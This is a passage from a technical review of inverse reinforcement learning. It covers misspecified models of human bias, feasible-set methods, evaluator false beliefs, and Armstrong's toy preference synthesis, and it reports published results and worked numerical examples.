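Shah and colleagues ran the joint training without the nearly optimal start to see what that start contributed. This version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best, at 72.4%, but recovered only 2.6% of the reward. It also predicted best for each of the other eleven demonstrators, and recovered no more than 2.6% of the reward from any of them. The exact planner always predicted worst, even when it recovered nearly all the reward.

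The true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so optimising a random reward function would earn about zero on average, as Shah told Filan. A score of 2.6%, with a margin of 3.7 points, is no better than that. It also suggests that the network had not found the reversed pair, because flipping every sign would have sent the optimal planner to the worst squares, for a score far below zero. If some runs had found the true pair and others the reversed one, the average could have been near zero, but scores would have varied much more between runs.

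More probably, the rewards had become a code that worked only with the planner trained alongside them. Suppose the network learned to treat a 1 on a square as "the goal is to the left" and a 2 as "the goal is to the right". It would reproduce the agent's moves, and would often still predict them correctly after the walls moved. But an optimal planner given the same numbers would go to a square marked 2 and stay there.

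The published score is 2.6%, with the same margin, for all twelve demonstrators, which is hard to explain by chance and may be an error in the code or the table. A second version provides a check, since it also lacked the nearly optimal start but trained the planner and the rewards in turn. It scored between −8.7% and −0.8%. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 63.0% of the moves, and Algorithm 2 predicted 63.6%. The rewards they inferred were worth −4.2% and 88.5% of the maximum, respectively, so two methods can predict almost equally well even when only one has found the reward.

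The reason the exact planner predicted so badly is less clear. Its 25.7% accuracy on the optimal demonstrator is little better than picking one of the five possible moves at random. Perhaps its values for different moves were nearly tied. Shah described this happening in a network whose weights he had set by hand. That network might rate the best move at 3.3 and another at 3.25. An optimal planner uses only the order of the values, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with β at 1 would choose the better of those two moves just 51% of the time.

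A researcher with human data has only the prediction scores to choose by. They would pick, for all twelve demonstrators, the joint training without the nearly optimal start, and could not detect the mistake.

This difficulty applies to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, which infers a reward together with how far ahead people look, using data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method, it raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9% to 64.7% in the first task and from 62.9% to 71.8% in the second. But in Shah and colleagues' experiment, dropping the nearly optimal start improved prediction by a similar amount and lost almost all the reward, so better predictions are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. The newer method is less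 likely to fail this way because its planners differ only in how far ahead they look. Its reward is also consistent with the standard method's, though both could be wrong.

### One bias for every task

Shah and colleagues name two main limits of their experiment. The demonstrators were all simulated, and each had the same bias on every board. People probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on rules of thumb suited to each task. For example, a planner learned from how someone drives could mispredict how they spend money.

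The design also left out most false beliefs. The network could learn one distorted model of how moves work and apply it to every board, but it couldn't represent an agent that is wrong about one particular board, like the walker who thinks the noodle shop is open.

By 2020 Shah had lost much of his enthusiasm for the approach. He told Filan that he now mostly accepted the case for simply assuming the Boltzmann model. He still thought AI systems would have to allow for human biases at some point, but he wouldn't bet on this algorithm mattering for the alignment of advanced AI.

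A person's way of choosing may also change while they are being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. Suppose the observer knows only that this person's average regret shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the same options are available every time, the observer can find the best one with a very crude rule that assigns all the reward to whatever the person chose last. An observer who follows this rule loses at most about one choice's worth of reward more than the person loses while learning.

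However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn the sizes of the rewards from such a person. Someone who settles on thrillers may not show whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable. If the person's choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known β, an observer who fixes the sum of the rewards can work out their sizes from how often the person chooses each option. The crude rule would do well on a score like Shah and colleagues', which depends mostly on finding the best option.

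### Alternatives to learning the planner and the reward together

Later researchers have mostly made the joint problem easier by supplying part of the answer or trying to infer less. Banerjee and colleagues supplied the reward when they inferred their drivers' habits of attention. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to propose cognitive models and fits those models to human choices, including 200 choices by each of 548 people in a planning task. The experimenters know the payoffs in such a task, as in the first stage of Algorithm 1. The resulting planner is one that a person can read and criticise, unlike a network's weights.

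*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't model the planner. It takes several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function under which they all stay within their limits. The tester no longer has to know how the demonstrators go wrong, only how far short of optimal they can fall. The answer is less definite, however. Unless something else excludes it, the set will contain the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every demonstrator is optimal under it.

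*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a more modest proposal for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method gives every choice the same β. The paper varies β so that choices that probably reflect a bias have less influence on the inferred reward.

In *GRAIL* (2026), the task is only to recognise which goal an agent is heading for. One gridworld test had two possible goals and agents that consistently preferred some routes over equally short ones. A method that treats all the shortest routes as equally likely can confuse the goals when the preferred route obscures the steps that would distinguish them. GRAIL learned these preferences from demonstrations and identified the goal every time from only 20% to 40% of the walk.

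The largest improvement on the original benchmark came from *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Like Algorithm 1, the method needs boards with known rewards, but it trains a network to infer rewards directly from a policy, without learning a planner. Schwarzer and colleagues used 5,000 boards for training and 2,000 for checking progress, and ran 30 trials. For all twelve kinds of demonstrator, the method came close to the maximum and equalled or beat Algorithm 1. They suspect that Algorithm 1 performs worse because it must first approximate the planner and then work backwards through the approximation.

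Their method also works when the demonstrator barely attempts the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target without the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for keeping the object close to the target, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. In a simpler task, the demonstrator circled the target's mirror image on the opposite side of the workspace. Training on the inferred rewards still led to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. This demonstrator resembles the reversed agent, but the reversal causes no difficulty here because the training examples pair each behaviour with its goal.

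Passing the test therefore means something different for this method, because the tester has already supplied thousands of correct answers and the method depends on new agents behaving like those in its training data. If it were trained on arms that circle the target's mirror image and then tested on one that circles the target itself, it would put the target on the wrong side.

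## When the simulated agent has a bias the method did not expect

Most of these procedures start from some idea of how agents go wrong, whether a person writes it in or the procedure learns it from examples, so a tester needs to know what happens when that idea is false. A *crossed design* shows this directly. The tester builds several kinds of agent, writes an observer that assumes each kind, and runs every observer on every agent. For the corridor, where the library is really worth 2.5 times as much as the coffee, two agents and two observers give these conclusions:

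| Agent | Observer assumes a flawless planner | Observer assumes a two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless planner, sets off right | The library is worth more than 1.23 times the coffee | The coffee is worth nothing or less |
| Two-step lookahead, sets off left | The library is worth between 1 and 1.23 times the coffee | The library is worth more than the coffee |

If the observer's assumption is wrong, it reaches a false conclusion that still fits every move the agent makes, whereas a correct assumption leads to a conclusion that is vague but true. Statisticians call this mismatch between the assumption and the agent *misspecification*.

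In an early post on the problem, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (February 2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that a wrong model of a person can lead to wrong conclusions about what that person values. The mistake needn't involve a bias. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied observers who are wrong about which options the agent had, and found that the effects were catastrophic in some cases. For example, if the observer doesn't know the library is closed, a sensible walk to the café looks like a preference for coffee.

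### Eight biases in one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used a crossed design with eight simulated biases. They started from one round of value iteration, also called a Bellman update:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)],

where P is the probability of reaching s′ and r is the reward for that move. Each bias changes one part of the equation:

| Bias | Change to the update |
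|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to one |
| Optimism or pessimism | P is multiplied by exp(ω(r + γV)) and rescaled; a positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier |
| Loss aversion | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as −c log(1 + r) |
| Caring about the best moment | max[r, (1 − α)r + αV] replaces r + γV |
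| Short-sighted discounting | γ is too low |
| Short-sighted planning | The updates stop after h rounds |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer first treated all 64 as equally likely, then watched up to 30 moves and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The exact calculation avoided the approximation errors that had greatly reduced the reward that Shah and colleagues' neural network earned.

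The score was the *log loss*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer finally assigns to the true reward function. Lower is better, and an observer that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann noise, with β at 10, whatever the agent's real bias was. The scores got much worse, and the choice of model mattered far more than which bias the agent had. In some cases, the observer would have scored better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial probabilities.

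An observer can do badly by becoming confident in the wrong reward function. If it gives the true one a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9. More data can increase the loss, because each further move that fits the wrong function makes the observer more confident in it.

One example uses an icy board with a hole and two rewards. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because the other is more than four steps away. The observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and such an agent would take that route only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the other. The observer therefore concludes that the agent values the two rewards roughly equally, although the agent never considered the farther one.

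An observer with an approximately correct model of the agent's bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true of observers that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and of observers that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, discounting the future too steeply and planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. A method that works for one bias can therefore also work for a similar one.

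### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues expected a perfectly rational agent to reveal the most about its values, at least to an observer with the correct model. Instead, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the biased agent revealed more. Agents revealed the most under optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1. When n is 0.1, this bias is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the agent sees outcomes with probabilities of 80% and 20% as having probabilities of 53% and 47%.

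A rational agent often does the same thing under many different reward functions. In certain squares next to the hole, for example, it steps away from the hole regardless of which of the two rewards is larger. An optimistic agent risks falling into the hole to go straight for the larger reward, so its move reveals which reward is larger.

The measure here is *mutual information*, which is how much seeing an agent's policy reduces uncertainty about its reward, on average. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between nothing and an option worth θ, where θ is a positive whole number. A rational agent always takes the option, so its policy contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which differs for each θ, so an observer that knows β and the exact policy can work out θ.

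Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation. A driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up its speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way for all four weights, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by guessing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if it put enough weight on speed. With this driver, the log loss fell to 0.690, about what the observer would get by narrowing the four weights to two.

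Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single estimate of the weights. The estimate's cosine similarity to the true weights, where 1 means the same proportions, was 0.999 for the driver with the shortest horizon and 0.350 for the one with the longest. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because they started its search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck elsewhere.

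In all these cases, the observer had to know the bias to benefit from it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. These results mean that a procedure may fail on a rational agent because the agent's behaviour contains too little information about its reward, rather than because the procedure is flawed. A tester can check this by calculating how much information the behaviour contains.

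### How much harm a small mistake can do

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the error in the model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃:

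KL = Σₐ π*(a) log[π*(a)/π̃(a)].

It is zero when the policies match, and grows as the person takes more actions that the model considers unlikely.

Their first result is pessimistic. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

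In their example, someone repeatedly picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are rewarding. This person's θ is close to 0, so they prefer low numbers, but they also overvalue a tiny interval next to 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so a model without this bias describes them almost perfectly. But an observer who uses that model and sees only one choice, from that interval, will infer that θ is close to 1.

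Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice because the quirk falls exactly on the observed choice. They also prove a milder bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL.

The average on the right is over the states the person visits. Because the bound is on squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error.

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple case that violates this condition on a three-by-three board. Moving up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between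 4 and 6.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For a corridor agent that discounts by 0.6 when the observer assumes 0.9, this gives 300. The actual divergence at the starting square is only about 2. The bound guarantees that a small enough mistake about discounting does little harm to the predicted behaviour, but it is much too loose to reassure anyone about a mistake of this size.

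Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. On three small boards, the observer had to infer the value of a goal from an agent that was short-sighted or overestimated its control. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from a pilot that misjudged the engines or was still learning. As the bias increased from zero, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

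They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a policy to imitate them. This test had a ground truth because the experimenters had placed the landing pad themselves. The observer's model of the player started as near-optimal and moved in stages towards the imitation policy, and the observer's estimate of the pad's position improved along the way. But each stage mixed in more of the correct model, so every change was an improvement. Researchers refining a model of a real person don't know which changes bring it closer to the truth.

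### Which mistakes inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes leave the answer intact. They write f for the planner that the observer assumes and g for the agent's real one. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at a reward function whose policy under f matches the agent's real policy. The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

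1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most because it means the observer's answer is equivalent to the truth. The second requires the method to work when its model is correct. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The stricter one requires two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one only requires them to have the same optimal policies.

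Suppose an agent makes a single choice between the library, worth 10, coffee, worth 6, and nothing. The observer assumes Boltzmann noise with β at 1 and sets the value of nothing at zero. It then infers the other two values from the logarithms of how often the agent chooses them relative to nothing:

| Agent | Chooses library, coffee, nothing | Inferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with β at 0.5 | 88%, 12%, 1% | 5, 3, 0 |
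| Chooses by rank, ignoring the size of the rewards | 90%, 8%, 2% | 3.8, 1.4, 0 |
| Impulsive about coffee | 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.7, 1.9, 0 |

For the first agent, the observer halves both values, which changes no decision. For the second, it correctly identifies the library as the best option but gets the proportions wrong. The observer values a coin toss between the library and nothing at 1.9 and a coffee at 1.4, so it would choose the coin toss. The agent's true values are 5 for the coin toss and 6 for the coffee, so the agent would prefer the coffee. For the third agent, the observer misidentifies the best option.

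Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those agents that might take any action but are most likely to take the best ones. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong β. A model that assumes optimal behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification. This fits Shah and colleagues' result that their exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7% when the optimal agent's choices became noisy. Maximum causal entropy, another common model, assumes that an agent values unpredictability in its own actions as well as reward. By the stricter standard, it is robust only to a wrong weight on unpredictability.

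None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the observer assumes that the corridor agent discounts by 0.9. The observer can't distinguish the true rewards from a version in which stepping onto the square beside the library gives a reward of −45, going on from there into the library gives 60 and stepping back gives 50. At 0.9, the walk to the library is worth 8.1 under both. But if the agent really discounts by 0.8, the walk is worth 6.4 under the true rewards and 0.8 × (−45) + 0.64 × 60 = 2.4 under the altered ones, which is less than the agent would get from a coffee.

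A smaller mistake can cause the same problem, for example if the real discount factor is 0.89 and a loss of 450 is followed by a gain of 510. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between reward functions. A model is ε-robust if the inferred and true reward functions are never more than ε apart. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

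Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, and for leaving open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two as limitations. Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions each analysis allows. Hong and colleagues' experiments had a single unknown number, so the reward function could not combine a large penalty on one square with an offsetting gain on the next. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, although they accept that restricting the rewards can remove some of their counterexamples. A procedure that favours small rewards would also avoid the strange reward functions in the corridor.

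This matters for recovery tests because testers usually put rewards on a few squares and restrict the procedure's search to those squares. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a procedure like Ku's would work, since it has to find a person's whole utility function.

### Keeping every reward function that could be right

Another response is to stop assuming a particular bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this by keeping the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrators' losses stay within stated limits. Suppose the observer knows that coffee is worth 4 to the short-sighted corridor agent and wants to infer L, the value of the library. By going for coffee, the agent loses 0.81L − 4. If the stated limit is 4.1, L can be anything up to 10, which just includes the true value of 10. If the limit is 2, L can be at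 most 7.4, so the feasible set excludes the true value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* includes a test on a 20-by-20 board with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and planned as if the others didn't exist. A standard method that assumes noisy choices was still far from the truth with data from all 20 demonstrators. Under the rewards it inferred, the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible return by 0.564 after one demonstrator and by 0.550 after all 20. With the feasible-set method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. This method could combine the demonstrators' knowledge because each one's constraint ruled out some of the wrong rewards.

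The same approach helped a small language model learn to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools correctly. The standard method scored the perfect answer above one with at most one error 32% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The feasible-set method did so 70% of the time on average.

This method can handle a bias that nobody has thought of if the limits are correct. The tester can calculate the limits for a synthetic agent from its true reward, but finding them for a person requires knowing how much value the person loses through mistakes, which is close to what the procedure is meant to find out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching how well the method performs, but a limit that is too tight could exclude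 the true values without any obvious sign.

The method also has to choose one reward function from the set. To avoid one that makes everything equally good, it picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead average over a bounded part of the set. They show that giving all rewards between −1 and 1 equal weight, which seems neutral, makes some policies more likely than others before any data are observed. Their own weighting corrects this, but they assume that the observer already knows how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Their work therefore addresses the ambiguity that remains when the observer's model of the agent is right, but not the errors caused by a wrong model.

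### Missed details and false beliefs

People can also give misleading evidence because they overlook something. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't infer from this whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

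In their model, the probability of a path depends on Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour, so a person who pays no attention to a feature behaves the same as one who doesn't care about it. Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered rewards better with these requests than with random ones or by simply collecting more data.

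The method depends on inattention making demonstrations vary. Someone who always passes too close to the laptop because they misjudge the distance would produce consistent demonstrations. Nothing would prompt the robot to ask about them, and it would probably learn the mistake as a preference.

False beliefs cause a similar problem when people judge an AI system's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They write the true value of an episode and the evaluator's feedback as

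value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is how much the person values feature i, λᵢ is how far the feature is really present, and εᵢ is how far the person believes it is.

Suppose the two features are "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand has grasped it". If the evaluator believes that both are true in every video and gives a score of 10, the system learns only that their values add up to 10, not whether hovering near the ball is worth anything. The score for one video in which the evaluator correctly sees the hand only hovering would settle this. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* when no such ambiguity remains about the value of possible episodes.

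This calculation requires knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know this exactly, so they allow a broader model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, it gives the right values even if it doesn't match how the evaluator actually thinks. A broader model protects against more mistakes, but generally needs more varied feedback to become complete. Their results are theoretical, and their suggestion of building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model is still untested. A recovery test could first use a simulated evaluator whose false belief the covering model should be able to represent, and then one whose false belief it can't represent.

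### How far a pass carries over to a new bias

A procedure that passes on a long list of biases can still fail on a new one, depending on how the new bias changes behaviour. By Skalse and Abate's looser standard, a procedure that assumes Boltzmann noise can pass with any number of agents that usually take their best action, then fail with the first agent that usually doesn't. Short-sightedness, temptation and false beliefs can all make an agent regularly choose a worse action, so they test the procedure much more severely than another kind of random error would.

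A tester can measure this by leaving biases out. One person could build the procedure using seven of Chan and colleagues' eight biases, and another could test it on the eighth. Two of the eight are kinds of short-sightedness, and an observer that knows one already does fairly well on the other, so the tester should leave out both together. The tester should also try an agent from outside the list, such as the walker who gets bored with whichever restaurant it visited last.

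A score of nine out of ten on simulated biases doesn't mean that the procedure has a 90% chance of inferring a person's values correctly. The tester chose biases that were easy to name and write as equations, and human biases may not be. People also have several biases at once, and a procedure that handles two biases well separately may misinterpret the behaviour they produce together.

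## Merging conflicting values: a sorting robot and simulated reflective equilibrium

Every agent so far had a single reward function, even if the agent pursued it badly. People often want things that conflict, and they also have opinions about which of their wants should count. A specification that aims at values after reflection has to merge these wants and opinions into one utility function. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour doesn't determine values, worked through one way to do this for an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). Another group built a computer model of reflective equilibrium, which Ku suspects is what people's higher-order criteria amount to.

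### A robot with contradictory preferences

The robot works in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. The belt brings in blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes"), moving them one square to the right at each time step and eventually out of the room. Armstrong imagined that sloppy training had left the robot with many overlapping models of its job. Each model supports a *partial preference*, a comparison between two situations that differ only in where one object is. When asked about a preference, the robot answers more or less strongly depending on the wording of the question, so each partial preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

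These are the average weights, where an object's "own" bin is the one it belongs in:

| Partial preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Own bin is better than the other type's bin | 20 | 17 |
| Own bin is better than the floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor is better than the other type's bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor is better than the belt | 2 | 0 |
| Each square further right on the belt is worse | 1 | 1 |

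The robot cares less about bleggs, so Armstrong subtracted 3 from each of the first four weights. That would make the fourth −1, but weights can't be negative, so the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt.

The other weights contradict each other. If a rube's own bin is 12 better than the floor, and the floor is 12 better than the blegg bin, the rube bin should be 24 better than the blegg bin. But the robot puts the difference at 20 when asked directly.

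### From weights to one utility function

Armstrong resolves the contradiction with a formula that minimises an "energy", meaning the total mismatch between the utilities and the preferences. His results match a weighted least-squares rule, which chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ w [U(better) − U(worse) − w]².

Each preference asks for a gap equal to its weight w, and heavier preferences have more influence. Suppose the floor is worth 0 to the robot, a rube in the rube bin x, and a rube in the blegg bin −x. The sum for the three bin preferences is then

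20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)²,

which is smallest when x is 10.46. This is a compromise between the 10 that the first preference implies and the 12 that the other two imply. The same calculation gives 8.60 for bleggs. So far, the robot gains 10.46 for each rube it sorts correctly and 8.60 for each blegg, and loses the same amounts for sorting them wrongly.

### The odd value of a blegg on the belt

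Each square of the belt is worse by 1 than the square to its left, so sensible values for a blegg on the four squares would be 0, −1, −2 and −3, with −4 for leaving the room. The formula instead gave 2, 1, 0 and −1, with −2 for leaving.

The differences between these numbers are right, but the numbers are all too high. The robot can compare two positions on the belt, and it can compare the floor with the bins, but no preference connects the two groups. When two groups are incomparable, Armstrong's procedure gives them the same average value, here zero. The sensible values average −2, so the procedure raised them all by 2.

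As a result, a blegg at the left end of the belt is worth more than one on the floor. If the robot were holding a blegg as time ran out and couldn't reach a bin, it would put the blegg back on the belt, although none of its preferences favours the belt over the floor. The procedure also halved the penalty for losing a blegg. The problem didn't affect rubes because the robot does prefer them on the floor, and the penalty for losing one was 4.44.

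Armstrong could only tell that these values were wrong because he knew how he had built the robot. In a person, a similar result might be mistaken for an unusual but genuine preference.

### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong then gave the robot some *meta-preferences*, or preferences about its own preferences. One, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. That weight is enough to cancel utilities as large as −4.44 because a meta-preference in this procedure changes the weights of the preferences below it, and the two preferences about the belt have weights of only 2 and 1. Both weights drop to zero, which removes the belt and the odd values from the utility function.

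This repair depended on luck, or on Armstrong's choice, because the procedure has no step that detects a badly chosen starting point. If the meta-preference's weight had been 0.5, the odd values for bleggs would only have been halved, and without the meta-preference they would not have changed. A tester who looked only at the final utility function would have missed the fault, which is a good reason to inspect each stage separately.

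Removing the belt, the untidy part of the robot's values, also removed its reason to avoid situations it didn't understand. Armstrong imagines that unrecognisable objects begin to arrive and the robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about the bins can ignore the objects, so it has no reason to press the button. A robot that still cares about the belt may suspect that each strange object counts partly as a rube or a blegg. If an object that is half rube and half blegg leaves the room, the robot could lose 2.22 + 1 = 3.22, so a cautious robot might press the button.

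A second meta-preference, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. It moves each bin preference by 1 towards the midpoint between the two types. The weights become 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. The formula now gives 9.84 for a rube and 9.22 for a blegg.

A third meta-preference is to subtract each preference's standard deviation from its weight before combining them, so that preferences the robot expresses inconsistently count for less. This gives 9 and 8.40, the values that standard deviations of 1 for the first preference and 2 for the other two would produce. Armstrong combines this answer with the previous one according to the weight of the meta-preference and a default weight, d, for the standard synthesis. A simple average gives 9.42 and 8.81. The robot has no preference about d, so the procedure's designer has to choose it.

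*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the general version of the procedure as a synthesis that sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top level down. After each level, the synthesis updates the rules for combining the next.

### Where the robot is wrong about itself

Armstrong also considered a second robot doing the same job. When asked in advance, the first robot says it cares equally about both robots' scores, so its utility is their sum. Halfway through, it turns out to be competitive and wants to catch up with the other robot first. After that, it no longer minds which of them scores.

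Its utility is then roughly the smaller of twice its own score and the sum of both scores. If it has 3 and the other robot has 5, the smaller number is 6. One more point for itself would raise that to 8, while one more for the other robot would leave it at 6. Armstrong uses a smoothed version of this minimum.

Suppose the robot has a strong meta-preference for following the preferences it will have later, and believes that these will be the impartial ones. The synthesis predicts more accurately that they will be the competitive ones, so it chooses the competitive version. This case is useful to a tester because the robot's standard is clear and only its prediction is wrong.

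The robot's standards often don't determine what it should do. If purple cubes start arriving, the robot might ignore them, treat them as partial rubes with a smaller reward, or begin using the two middle bins. Armstrong says the choice depends on how machine learning extends the concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on further meta-preferences.

### An agent that exists only on paper

Armstrong looked for a real machine-learning agent that used several slightly contradictory models and was transparent enough for the example. He couldn't find one, so he invented the robot and calculated its utilities.

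He also assumed that the steps he left to machine learning would work. One step is to recognise that differently worded questions are about the same preference. Another is to recognise that the robot's tiny preferences for some floor tiles over others, each with a weight of 0.001, are noise. Armstrong says that he introduced unimportant differences and then declared that the algorithm would correctly label them as unimportant. For most of the example, he also assumed that it was already clear what the robot's internal symbols refer to. These are some of the hardest steps in reading values from a brain.

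A commenter on the post raised a related problem with deriving the weights from answers to questions. People may make some errors in all their answers, such as failing to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others. Averaging over different wordings removes errors that vary with the wording, but not errors common to all of them.

The example still served Armstrong's purpose. It exposed the problem with incomparable groups, and working through it led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

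### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements, is older and comes from philosophy. Nelson Goodman proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*

Critics complained that the method was too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replied with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed pool of sentences and a list of which sentences imply which others. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it currently accepts, and its *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

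- *Account* is how well the theory fits the commitments: A = 1 − (D/N)². N is the number of sentences, not counting negations. D increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the agent has no view.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies for its size: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
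- *Faithfulness* is how far the agent has kept its original commitments: F = 1 − (D₀/N)², where D₀ is the number of original commitments it has dropped or now denies. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues used

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F.

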